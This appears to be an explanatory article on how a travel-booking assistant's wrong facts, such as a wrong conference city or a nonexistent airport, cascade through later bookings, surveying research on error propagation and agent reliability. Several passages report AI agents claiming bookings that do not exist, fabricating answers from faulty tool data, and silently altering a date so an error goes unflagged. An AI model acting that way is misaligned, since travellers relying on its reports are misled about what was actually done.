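# How a chat assistant's factual errors carry into bookings and other actions, and why this matters for safety

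## The wrong conference year and the nonexistent airport

An AI travel assistant plans or books a trip that a person describes in ordinary language. It first settles where and when the person is travelling, then looks for a flight, a hotel near the venue and a ride from the airport. Each step relies on facts from earlier ones, so an assistant that gets the city or the date wrong uses the same mistake in the flight and hotel searches. If it can also pay, the traveller ends up with confirmed reservations in the wrong place or the wrong week. The first wrong fact in such a sequence is the *source error*, and the mistakes that follow from it make up an *error cascade*.

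Errors can also cascade when an assistant orders supplies or fills in a form, because later steps build on earlier ones. Trips make good examples because anyone can check which city hosted a conference, on which days, and whether an airport exists.

### The ExploreLLM study

*Beyond ChatBots* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) contains an early description of the problem, although the study was about something else. The researchers, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, suspected that a chatbot's long text replies are a poor way to plan anything complicated. They built a prototype, ExploreLLM, that splits a request into sub-tasks and shows each one as a card. For a trip to Tokyo, the cards included dates and duration, flights, accommodation, travel documents and public transport. When the user opened a card, the prototype sent a second prompt to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, requesting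 a recommendation and at least five options, with an instruction to make sure the options were valid. The user then ticked the ones they liked.

The prototype saved the options users ticked and added them to every later prompt, along with any preferences they typed. A button at the end turned the whole exploration into a summary. One participant, P2 in the paper, typed that they wanted somewhere clean and cheap and was pleased to see this carry over to other cards. A ticked option that named the wrong city would have carried over in the same way.

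Eight people tried the prototype between 6 and 10 November 2023. Each chose a destination and planned a trip there twice, once in ChatGPT and once in ExploreLLM, with less than five minutes for each attempt. Five started with ChatGPT and three with ExploreLLM, so that practice on the first attempt would not always favour the same system. All eight recorded their screens and thought aloud, and two of the researchers searched the transcripts for common themes.

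Most of those themes concern the interface. Participants found ChatGPT wordy and generic, and they liked the cards. They also noticed wrong information several times, in both systems, and the paper describes two cases from ExploreLLM.

P2 asked for a trip to NeurIPS 2023, a large annual machine learning conference. The prototype sensibly began with a sub-task to find out where the conference takes place, but it then tried to find the location of the 2022 meeting instead, and gave it as Vancouver, Canada. P2 was confused, looked it up and found that NeurIPS 2022 had taken place in New Orleans.

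P6 wanted to fly from London to India. One option was Emirates flight EK6 from London Gatwick to "Kolkata Bhawanipur", with a stop in Dubai. P6 objected that there is no airport at Bhawanipur. The phrase presumably looks plausible because Bhawanipur is a neighbourhood of Kolkata, which does have an airport. Ma and colleagues also checked the flight number and found that EK6 leaves from Heathrow, not Gatwick. They do not report that P6 noticed this second mistake, and P6 could easily have booked a taxi to the wrong airport.

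They wrote of the Vancouver case that such errors "get propagated to downstream tasks such as hotel booking" and badly disrupt the whole experience. They added that such hallucination "has significant safety implications" and limits how far users will trust the system to act without them. This is a striking claim for a paper about card layouts, but the paper does not develop it much. Its discussion moves on to better tools and better grounding, which means tying the model's statements to reliable data.

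The study is limited as evidence about bookings because ExploreLLM had no tools and booked nothing. Its "lookup" of the conference city was an answer GPT-4 generated from its training, without a search. The paper describes no list of Vancouver hotels and does not follow the error from card to card, so the remark about propagation is a reasonable reading of the design, supported by one participant's confusion. The sample was also small and unusual. The researchers recruited eight people who were easy to reach, of whom seven were between 25 and 34, seven lived in the United States, and all used chatbots at least a few times a week.

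The two errors are on record because the participants caught them. An error that nobody caught would have gone unrecorded, and the Gatwick mistake came to light only because the researchers checked that one sentence. The study therefore doesn't show how often errors occurred or how often participants caught them. The conditions also made errors easier to catch. Participants chose their own destinations, so they probably knew something about them, they were thinking aloud, and P6 had one of the researchers on the call. Even so, while a page was loading, P6 wrongly guessed that the prototype was using a tool to search for flights. P2 and P6, who caught the errors, were also among the three participants who wanted the system to have tools.

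### The terms, applied to the trip

ExploreLLM and ChatGPT are both *assistants*, which are products that run on a language model and take instructions in ordinary language. The *model* is the part that produces the text, which in ExploreLLM is GPT-4. The assistant is the model plus everything around it, such as the cards, the stored preferences and the prompts. An *agent* is an assistant that also takes actions through software tools, over several steps. ExploreLLM was not an agent. If it had been, the conference trip would have gone roughly as follows.

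A *step* is one unit of the work, such as finding the conference city or comparing hotels. In some steps the agent only produces text, and in others it makes a *tool call*, a structured request to other software. A flight search needs an origin, a destination and a date, and each of these values is an *argument*. For someone flying from London to NeurIPS 2023, the arguments might be LHR for Heathrow, MSY for New Orleans and 9 December 2023. If the source error is placing the conference in Vancouver, the destination becomes YVR and the search returns real flights to the wrong city.

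Ma and colleagues sketched this design as future work. They would split flight booking into smaller questions, such as the dates and the place of departure, and pass the answers to a flight search engine as parameters. They saw tools as especially important because of the hallucinations. They seem right about flight numbers and departure airports, since a live timetable would have listed EK6 at Heathrow. But a flight search would not have helped with the conference city, because it has no information about where the traveller's conference is.

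The *commit step* is the one that changes something outside the conversation, such as paying, booking, cancelling or sending. Until then, a mistake is only text on a screen. In *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026), an interview piece from a Newsweek video series presented by the IT company Cognizant, Cognizant's Nambi Palanivelu leaves reasoning and recommending to the AI but says that "the system of record has to commit". The system of record is the database that holds the actual reservation. In the same piece, Andrew Jordan of Travelport, a company that connects airlines and hotels with travel agencies, says that an assistant asked for New York can't deliver Philadelphia and treat that as close enough. A booking does need an exact city, day and time, but Vancouver on 10 December and New Orleans on 10 December both meet that requirement, even when only one of them is correct.

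### Four ways to get a fact wrong

A *hallucination* is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. The model's claim that Bhawanipur has an airport is a clear example. The airport does not exist, and no timetable or airport directory would support the claim.

Ma and colleagues also call the Vancouver answer a hallucination, but it looks like an *outdated fact*, a statement that was true once and no longer is, or that is true of another year. According to NeurIPS's *2022 Fact Sheet* (2022), the conference met in Vancouver in 2019, went virtual for two years, and then met in New Orleans. Vancouver was therefore its last in-person venue before the 2022 meeting. The paper does not establish which kind of error it was. The difference matters for catching the error, because a check that only looks for a supporting source will catch the invented airport at Bhawanipur,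 which has no genuine page behind it, but may well miss Vancouver, which appears on plenty of genuine pages about the earlier conference.

Sources can also contain outdated facts. ServiceNow, a business software company, has a web page for the 2023 meeting, ServiceNow AI Research's *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), 2023*, which gives the correct city but the wrong dates, 28 November to 9 December 2023. The days and months match those in the company's entry for the year before, *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), 2022*, so somebody probably copied them over. An assistant that read the 2023 page faithfully would repeat the 2022 days and months without inventing anything.

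An assistant can also misread a correct source. The NeurIPS page for the 2022 conference gives the dates as 28 November to 9 December at the top. Further down, NeurIPS explains that only the first week had a physical component, in New Orleans, and that the second week was virtual. The in-person sessions ended on 3 December, so a program that uses the dates at the top for the trip will book six nights too many.

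The fourth source of error is the user. Suppose a traveller who went in 2022 tells the assistant that the conference is in New Orleans "at the end of November, like last year". The assistant won't catch this mistake by checking its plan against the request, because the request contains the same mistake.

A hotel reservation from 28 November looks the same whether its date came from the model's training, the ServiceNow page, a careless reading or the traveller's memory.

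### What depends on what

The conference trip is small enough to write out in full. Each line names a fact or a booking and what it rests on.

1. **Event and year:** the user's request.
2. **City:** event and year.
3. **Dates:** event and year.
4. **Conference registration:** event and year.
5. **Entry documents:** the country the city is in, and the traveller's nationality.
6. **Days off work:** the dates, plus travel time.
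7. **Flights:** the traveller's home airport, the city and the dates.
8. **Hotel:** the city, the venue's address and the dates, adjusted to the flights.
9. **Airport transfer:** the arrival airport, the landing time and the hotel's address.

A mistake in the first line can affect everything below it, and how it does so depends on whether it makes the city or the dates wrong. A mistake in the last line affects only one taxi ride.

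NeurIPS announced that its 2023 meeting would be at the Ernest N. Morial Convention Center in New Orleans, the same building as in 2022. It ran from 10 to 16 December, and the NeurIPS schedule lists the industry expo on the 10th, tutorials on the 11th, the main sessions from the 12th to the 14th and workshops on the last two days. If the prototype had correctly looked up the 2022 meeting, its first mistake, the wrong year, would have given the wrong dates but still the right city.

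| What the assistant believes | City | Dates | Effect on a trip to NeurIPS 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right year, right lookup | New Orleans | 10–16 December | None |
| Wrong year, right lookup | New Orleans | 28 November–3 December | Right route and hotel area, but the traveller is due home a week before the expo opens |
| Right year, wrong city | Vancouver | 10–16 December | Right days off work; flights, hotel, transfer and entry documents all for the wrong country |
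| Wrong year, wrong city | Vancouver | 28 November–3 December | Nothing usable |

The last row is closest to what P2 saw, though the paper gives only the city, not the dates the prototype would have used.

Flights, hotel and transfer depend on both the date and the city, so an error in either makes all three bookings wrong. If the year is wrong, the traveller needs the same flights and perhaps the same hotel two weeks later, which may only require a change fee. They also have to move their days off work, but can still use their entry documents. If the city is wrong, they have to redo the bookings and the entry documents, but can keep the same days off.

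Whether a flight search exposes the error can depend on the year the traveller enters. In early November 2023, a search for 28 November 2022 would have failed because the date had passed, but a search for 28 November 2023 would have worked and given the traveller no warning. NeurIPS refunded registrations for the 2023 meeting until 14 November, four days after the ExploreLLM study ended.

The list also depends on the event and year being enough to determine the city, which is no longer true for NeurIPS. The 2026 conference takes place in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. According to the NeurIPS calendar, the Atlanta and Paris meetings both run from 9 to 13 December, while Sydney starts on the 6th. An assistant planning "a trip to NeurIPS 2026" now has to ask which city the user means. If it picks Paris for someone who has registered for Atlanta, checking the dates won't reveal the mistake, because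 both meetings have the same dates.

### Booking assistants in late 2026

Assistants now take the actions that ExploreLLM could only suggest. In July 2025 OpenAI offered an agent to "plan and book travel itineraries" (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*). The company's newer personal agents, called Dots, have been able to pay through ChatGPT Wallet since 13 November 2026, at first for Pro subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, but OpenAI expects people in time to hand purchases over entirely, within limits they set (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). United Airlines has said it will block booking agents. Meta's Muse books flights, hotels and events, according to 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver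 vos voyages* (2026), which also mentions bookings gone wrong. Lola, which launched at the end of September, can reserve anything from a restaurant table to a complete trip inside the chat. It is a startup backed by Booking.com's parent company, Booking Holdings, and led by the founders of the search site Kayak, Skift reported, though it is often described as Booking.com's own, as in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026). In October Booking Holdings (2026) announced a second travel company, Vayo, in private beta and with a planned investment of $100 million. *Booking Holdings unveils AI travel startup Vayo, based in Seattle* (Bishop, 2026) described it as a bet that agents made for travel can beat general-purpose ones. In August Google began adding hotel booking through Google Pay to its AI search in the United States (Corry, 2026, *Google rolls out new travel features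 in AI mode*). Glenn Fogel, the chief executive of Booking Holdings, imagined going further in an interview with Fortune (2026), with an assistant that expects a flight to Aspen to fail and proposes going by road, and a traveller whose single "yes" rebooks the trip, refunds the cancelled leg and orders the rental car.

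## Theory of how one wrong fact reaches many later steps

When the traveller in Glenn Fogel's example says a single "yes", they also accept every fact the assistant relied on, including some it settled much earlier and no longer displays.

### How a fact gets carried forward

A language model writes a little text at a time, and each addition depends on the text so far, which includes the user's request, the results from tools, and the model's own earlier writing. Suppose an agent planning the NeurIPS trip writes "the conference is in Vancouver" at its second step. When it later looks for a hotel, that sentence is still in the text and looks the same as one copied from the conference website. The model could look the city up again, but it has little reason to, because the text already answers the question.

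*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), a survey of how engineers build agents, expresses this loop as equations. At step t, the agent updates its memory M using the old memory, a new observation O, its previous reasoning Z, and the feedback E from its last action.

M(t) = μ( M(t−1), O(t), Z(t−1), E(t−1) )

The agent then produces new reasoning from M(t) and O(t), and chooses an action based on that reasoning and M(t). The important term is Z(t−1), the model's earlier reasoning, which enters the memory alongside the observations. The equation has no term for whether anybody checked that reasoning, but a developer can add one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's memory should keep the source, time and uncertainty of each fact, together with the conclusions that depend on it, so that a change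 in the fact also cancels those conclusions.

Without such a record, an error can reach later steps in three ways. The simplest is copying, as when the agent enters the wrong city in the flight search and again in the hotel search. Researchers can isolate this effect by planting the error themselves. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers inserted a wrong argument in a valid format and compared the result with a run of the same task without the planted error.

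An error can also enter a calculation, which makes it harder to recognise. Suppose the agent has the 2022 dates and plans a stay from 28 November to 4 December. It multiplies six nights by $180 and reports a hotel budget of $1,080. The arithmetic is right, but the total contains no date, so a user who reads only the budget cannot check it against the conference calendar.

Finally, the wrong fact can disappear from the text the model works with while its consequences remain. Long tasks produce more text than a model can work with at once, so many assistants replace the older part with a summary. The summary might keep "hotel reserved, six nights, near the Vancouver convention centre" and lose the line in which the agent guessed the city. Wang and colleagues warn about summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified". Even if the agent later finds out that the conference is in New Orleans,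 it has to work out which bookings assumed Vancouver without the text that would have shown this.

A confirmed booking can carry an error as well. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a travel system in which a conventional planning program plans the trip and an agent books each item. The agent may depart from the plan, for example by choosing a different hotel to stay within the budget. The system then treats that hotel as fixed and plans the remaining bookings around it. This keeps the trip coherent and avoids unnecessary cancellations. But if the agent departed from the plan by mistake, the later bookings are made to fit that mistake. The paper gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the design goes wrong.

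### Many steps, each with a small chance of error

The usual first estimate of how often a long task succeeds assumes that the task needs all n of its steps and that each step succeeds independently with probability p. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. For fifty steps at 99% each, that is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) contains a short proof of the formula and of a convenient bound. With an error rate of ε per step, the chance of success over n steps is at most e^(−εn). For small error rates the two are nearly equal, so the chance of success depends mainly on the error rate multiplied by the number of steps. An agent that halves its error rate can take about twice as many steps with the same overall reliability. Wang and colleagues note that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below one half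 at 69 steps. If the nine lines of the conference trip were independent steps, the whole trip would be correct 91% of the time at 99% accuracy per line, and 63% of the time at 95%.

The formula is a good reason not to trust a high score on single steps, but it describes a trip poorly because its assumptions fail in several ways.

The flight, the hotel and the transfer all depend on the same city, so the steps are not independent. This dependence can make a perfect run more likely than pⁿ, because errors cluster in a few trips, but it can also make one less likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong answers inserted into the history made a model's later steps less accurate.

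Agents also correct some of their errors, but the formula counts every error as final. In *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), agents recovered unaided from roughly half of the errors the researchers recorded.

Some steps do not affect the outcome. If an agent misreads the breakfast price at a hotel it then rejects, the mistake makes no difference to the traveller. Counting every action in the log as a necessary step makes n too large and the forecast too pessimistic.

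To include recovery, Wang and colleagues use a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails for good with probability b. They set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05 for illustration. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and only about half of those are clean. When r rises to 0.25, about 60% survive and nearly all of them are clean. A fairly modest ability to notice and repair errors therefore changes the outcome more than one would expect from the pⁿ formula.

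In this model, b is close to zero for a trip to the wrong city, because the mistake need not cause a crash and the contaminated runs can finish. With b at zero, q still at 0.03 and nine steps, 24% of trips end contaminated if the agent never recovers, and about 10% if it recovers with probability 0.25 at each step. Those trips end with confirmation emails, so a system that counts only crashes and error messages would record all of them as successes.

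### The half-life argument

There is also a debate about how reliability falls as tasks get longer for AI agents in general. It began with data from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared agents' success rates with the time people needed for the same tasks. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

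In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that the results could be explained by assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This chance is known as the *hazard rate* in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies when things fail. With a constant hazard rate, the probability of success decays exponentially as tasks get longer, so the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

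The pⁿ formula, with task length in place of n, gives one reason to expect such a curve. If longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any subtask means failing the whole task, the hazard rate is roughly constant. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks do have this structure and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of one quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons, which suggests that the models are less reliable on short tasks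 than a constant hazard implies.

Ord came to the same conclusion in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026) withdraws the constant-hazard hypothesis, after a new analysis of METR's data fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp( −(t/s)ᵏ )

Here S(t) is the chance of surviving to time t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for humans.

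This makes a large difference at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of a little under two minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives about six seconds. Ord warned that a third curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long, so nobody knows the true figure. This uncertainty is a problem for booking assistants, which need high reliability because few people would accept one that gets only half of its trips right.

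The curve could also fall even if the hazard of each task stayed constant. Suppose an agent attempts 100 hard tasks and 100 easy ones, and each hour it fails 50% of the remaining hard tasks and 10% of the remaining easy ones. In the first hour it fails 60 of the 200, or 30%. That leaves 50 hard tasks and 90 easy ones, so in the second hour it fails 34 of 140, or 24%. The combined rate falls because the hard tasks drop out faster. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

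*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the footnote's claim. However precisely METR measures its curve, fitting either of the two flexible formulas cannot rule out a hazard that *rises* within each task. Running the same task several times helps, because it separates hard tasks from bad luck. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard, and found signs of a rising one for five of the strongest models in one data release. But this result also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own.

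Zhao tested the assumption behind pⁿ, that each step has a fixed chance of being right, on chains of small calculations in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at longer lengths. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The chance of getting a step right therefore varied with the length of the chain in these tests, although both models are small and chains of arithmetic are very different from travel booking.

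The debate leaves the shape of the curve open, and it also leaves out how many bookings go wrong in a failed trip. METR's data count completed tasks, so a trip with one wrong taxi and a trip with five wrong bookings would each be one failure. The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly over the length of the task. Much of it arises when the assistant settles the city and the dates. Adding a restaurant and a museum ticket makes the task longer but hardly changes the chance that the city is wrong.

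Zhao found that when the model received the correct answer to step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate went back to the level of a short task. This suggests confirming a trip's city and dates, then starting the bookings afresh from the confirmed values. However, Zhao points out that somebody has to verify the intermediate value first.

### Five bookings and one shared fact

A small example with illustrative numbers shows what the formula misses. A trip has five bookings, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. In one version, the errors are independent. In the other, all five bookings rely on a single fact, such as the city, which is wrong 5% of the time.

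| Wrong bookings in a trip | Independent errors | One shared fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% of trips | 95% of trips |
| One | 20.4% | 0% |
| Two, three or four | 2.3% | 0% |
| All five | about 1 trip in 3.2 million | 5% |
| Average number wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Independent errors affect 22.6% of trips, nearly always in a single booking. When all the bookings rely on the same fact, only 5% of trips have any error, but every booking in those trips is wrong.

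A company could report "95% of bookings correct" for either assistant. If it reported the share of trips with every booking correct, the second would look much better, at 95% against 77.4%. Neither figure measures how badly the other trips go wrong.

Suppose each wrong booking costs $300, so a completely spoiled trip costs $1,500. The average loss is then $75 per trip with either assistant. The two are about equally expensive for a large travel company that pays for its own mistakes, but quite different for someone who travels once a year. The first assistant will often cost that person $300. The second will rarely cost them anything, but when it does, they will lose $1,500 and the trip may no longer serve its purpose.

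On a real trip, one wrong flight can make a correct hotel booking useless, so independent errors cost more than the example suggests. Real trips also mix the two cases, since a booking can repeat a wrong city from an earlier step and contain a separate mistake.

### What a check can find

Comparing the bookings with one another catches independent errors reasonably well, but it misses an error in a fact they all share. If four bookings are for New Orleans and the hotel is in Vancouver, the hotel stands out. If the assistant had the wrong city from the start, the flight lands in Vancouver, the hotel is in Vancouver and the taxi goes from one to the other, so there is no mismatch to find.

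A check on the fact itself does much better. Suppose the assistant looks up the conference city on the official website before booking anything, and this catches 80% of wrong cities. Wrong trips fall from 5% to 1%, and the average loss falls from $75 to $15. The shared fact makes the worst trips worse, but it also means one check protects all five bookings. If the errors were independent, an equally good check on one booking would save only $12, and the assistant would need five such checks to get the average loss down to $15.

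The check has to come before the commit step. If it comes after payment, it saves only what the airline and hotel will refund.

A second check helps if it can find errors the first one missed. Wang and colleagues express the chance that both checks miss an error as the chance that the first misses it multiplied by the chance that the second misses it *given that the first did*. If the second check also catches 80%, and its misses are independent of the first's, only 4% of wrong cities get through both. Wrong trips fall to 0.2% and the average loss to $3. A second check with the same advertised accuracy adds nothing if it relies on the same outdated page as the first and makes the same mistake, and the loss stays at $15.

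Taking a majority vote among several copies of a model has the same problem. If five copies are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, at least three are wrong in only about 0.12% of cases. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes this kind of voting and states that errors must be independent and that copies which err must not converge on the same wrong answer. It justifies independence by giving each copy a different random seed and temperature, settings that vary how a model chooses its words. This may work for slips in arithmetic. It is much less convincing for the city of a conference, because a new random seed does not change what the model learned in training or what is on an old web page, so all five copies can vote for Vancouver for the same reason.

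### Loud and silent errors

A *loud error* makes a later step fail visibly, so the assistant needs no special check to detect it. A *silent error* passes through the later steps because the wrong value is still a valid one.

If an agent that books flights searches for the airport at "Kolkata Bhawanipur", the mistake will usually be noticeable, because no such airport exists and the search will return an error or no flights. Wrongly choosing Vancouver would not produce this signal, since the city has an airport, hotels and taxis, and every search returns sensible results. The more plausible a wrong value is, the less likely the booking system is to reject it.

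Daneshi and colleagues sort the failures of their booking agent in a similar way. In a Type I error, the agent fails to book anything, and trying again usually helps. In a Type II error, it makes a booking that contradicts the plan or doesn't fit the trip's schedule. Their system looks for Type II errors by comparing each booking with the plan and the schedule. If the plan itself wrongly lists Vancouver, a Vancouver hotel passes both comparisons.

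Their Type I errors also include hallucinated bookings, in which the agent reports a reservation that does not exist. The traveller would see nothing wrong, and the error becomes loud only if the software looks for the reservation in the booking system. So whether an error is loud depends on the tools and checks around the assistant as well as on the mistake. A search that requires an exact match will reject "Bhawanipur", while one that picks the nearest match may offer flights to Kolkata's real airport without warning. That would have helped P6, but with another misspelling it could lead to flights to the wrong city.

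An agent can also hide an error while trying to fix it. When a flight search fails because the date has passed, the agent may keep the day and month and change the year to the current one. This is sensible if the user merely mistyped the year. But if the date came from the previous year's conference, the change removes the agent's only warning that the date is wrong. A better repair would be to check the source of the date and find out why it was in the past.

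Tools can introduce silent errors of their own. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) uses the term *silent corruption* for a tool call that succeeds but returns wrong content of the right type and shape, such as a changed number or a list with one item missing. A hotel search that leaves out the cheapest hotel looks the same as one in which that hotel was full. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses *silent ingestion* for what the agent does with faulty data, which is to accept it the first time it sees it, without trying again or flagging a problem, and base its answer on it. In the paper's tests, agents tended to make up answers when the data was incomplete, but to report the failure honestly when the tool refused the request outright.

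A silent error may come to light later in the task. *SSCBench*, a 2026 benchmark, examines what an agent could have known after researchers planted an error. Later tool calls may reveal the truth in time, reveal it only after the error has affected a booking, or never reveal it. All three can happen with the same wrong city. If the agent registers the traveller for the conference first, the registration page shows New Orleans before the agent pays for a flight. If it books the flight first, it sees the correct city too late. If the traveller registered months ago, the agent may never open the page.

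## Experiments that plant an error and follow it

When researchers plant an error, they know what it is and where it starts, so they can trace its effect on later steps. Because the researchers choose the errors, these experiments cannot measure how often an assistant gets a city or a date wrong on its own.

### Mistakes in the model's own text

An early experiment used questions likely to produce errors instead of planting them. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number is prime, and another asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Each question in the third set listed twelve flights and asked whether a traveller could use them to get from one city to another.

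The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. When that first word was wrong, they justified it with a false claim. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. In the flight questions, the models supported a wrong "Yes" with a flight that was not on the list.

The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had therefore made many mistakes that they could identify when the earlier answer was not in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues called this *hallucination snowballing*.

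GPT-4 answered only about 17% of the questions correctly, but this is a poor measure of its general ability. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to answer with the wrong word would fail nearly all of them. When prompted to think step by step before answering, the models answered all the senator questions and at least 70% of the flight questions correctly.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted errors directly. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then checked the model's answer at turn 100.

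The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an error carried forward did not lower the score. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. They called this effect *self-conditioning*. If it also happens in booking agents, a wrong city could make unrelated mistakes more likely, such as misreading an arrival time.

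Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer. They did just as well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that these models did not refer back to their previous answers while reasoning, which may be why the errors did no harm. A booking agent can't work this way, because it has to look back to see which city the hotel should be in.

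Later work also suggests that reasoning only partly solves the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of task with failed attempts in the context. The models did worse, and their new solutions resembled the failed ones. The effect was strongest in small open models and weaker in frontier models. Labeling the earlier draft as incorrect did not remove the effect.

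*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether a model that reliably solves a problem still does so after wrong answers earlier in the conversation. The researchers ran each problem 50 times and compared accuracy with and without those wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, the two were almost unrelated (correlation 0.13). The paper concludes that even initially confident models can be steered into mistakes. But the correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73), so these models still tended to do well after wrong answers on the problems they handled well without them.

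Repairing one error may help an agent repair later ones. In the runs that Duan and colleagues examined, agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type. These rates could also mean that some types of error are easy to repair every time.

### Assumptions made before the facts arrive

People often give an assistant the details of a trip over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 600 instructions from existing tests. Each instruction was split into pieces, and a second model, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per turn. The study included more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

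On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. They often wrote a complete answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer when more information arrived. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop.

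One of the six tasks was to write commands for other software, much like a booking agent's tool calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.8% of these right from a complete instruction and 36.3% when the details came bit by bit. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7% to 62.9%.

Reasoning did not help here. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. In Sinha and colleagues' task, by contrast, each turn gave the model everything it needed, so it did not have to guess.

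The researchers also tried repeating all the details in a final message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it reached with a complete instruction at the start. The model had the same information in both cases, so the earlier conversation seems to have lowered the score. If a traveller mentions only after several messages that they mean the 2023 conference, they may therefore do better to start a new conversation with the full request than to correct the old one.

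The experiment did not plant a false fact, and its users were simulated. Its models date from early 2025 or before, but a year later Chen, Wu and Leskovec wrote in *Found in Conversation* (2026) that even frontier models still had the problem. They trained small models to treat a gradually revealed request like a complete one, which restored 92–100% of the performance on complete requests. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that the models have the ability but misjudge what the user intends. If so, an assistant could avoid some of these errors by asking which year the traveller means before it plans anything.

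### From a wrong figure to a finished report

The experiments so far measure how well the model performs after an error. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed the error itself as it changed form. They built a chain of four agents that write a financial report. The Researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings, the Analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, the Writer turns the results into prose, and the Reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each later agent receives just the text from the one before it, so only the Researcher can consult the filings.

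A program planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output across 140 questions. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Singh and Pawar describe what happens next as four states, which they illustrate with a false figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold. The last column shows what they call *escape probabilities*, which are how often an automatic check missed the planted errors when one agent handed its text to the next.

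| State | The Boeing error in this state | Escape probability at the next handover |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fact | A cost of $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion | 24.6% |
| Derived | A yearly increase of 8.3%, calculated from the false cost | 48.3% |
| Narrative | A sentence that links the increase to supply-chain disruptions | 89.3% |
| Invisible | A finished report that the Reviewer has approved as well reasoned | – |

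A reader can compare $71.2 billion with the filing directly. To check the 8.3%, they have to find the two figures it came from. The report's later discussion of supply chains then explains something that did not happen. An error can spread through a trip plan in the same way if "Vancouver" leads to a hotel budget in Canadian dollars and then to a recommendation to stay near the harbour.

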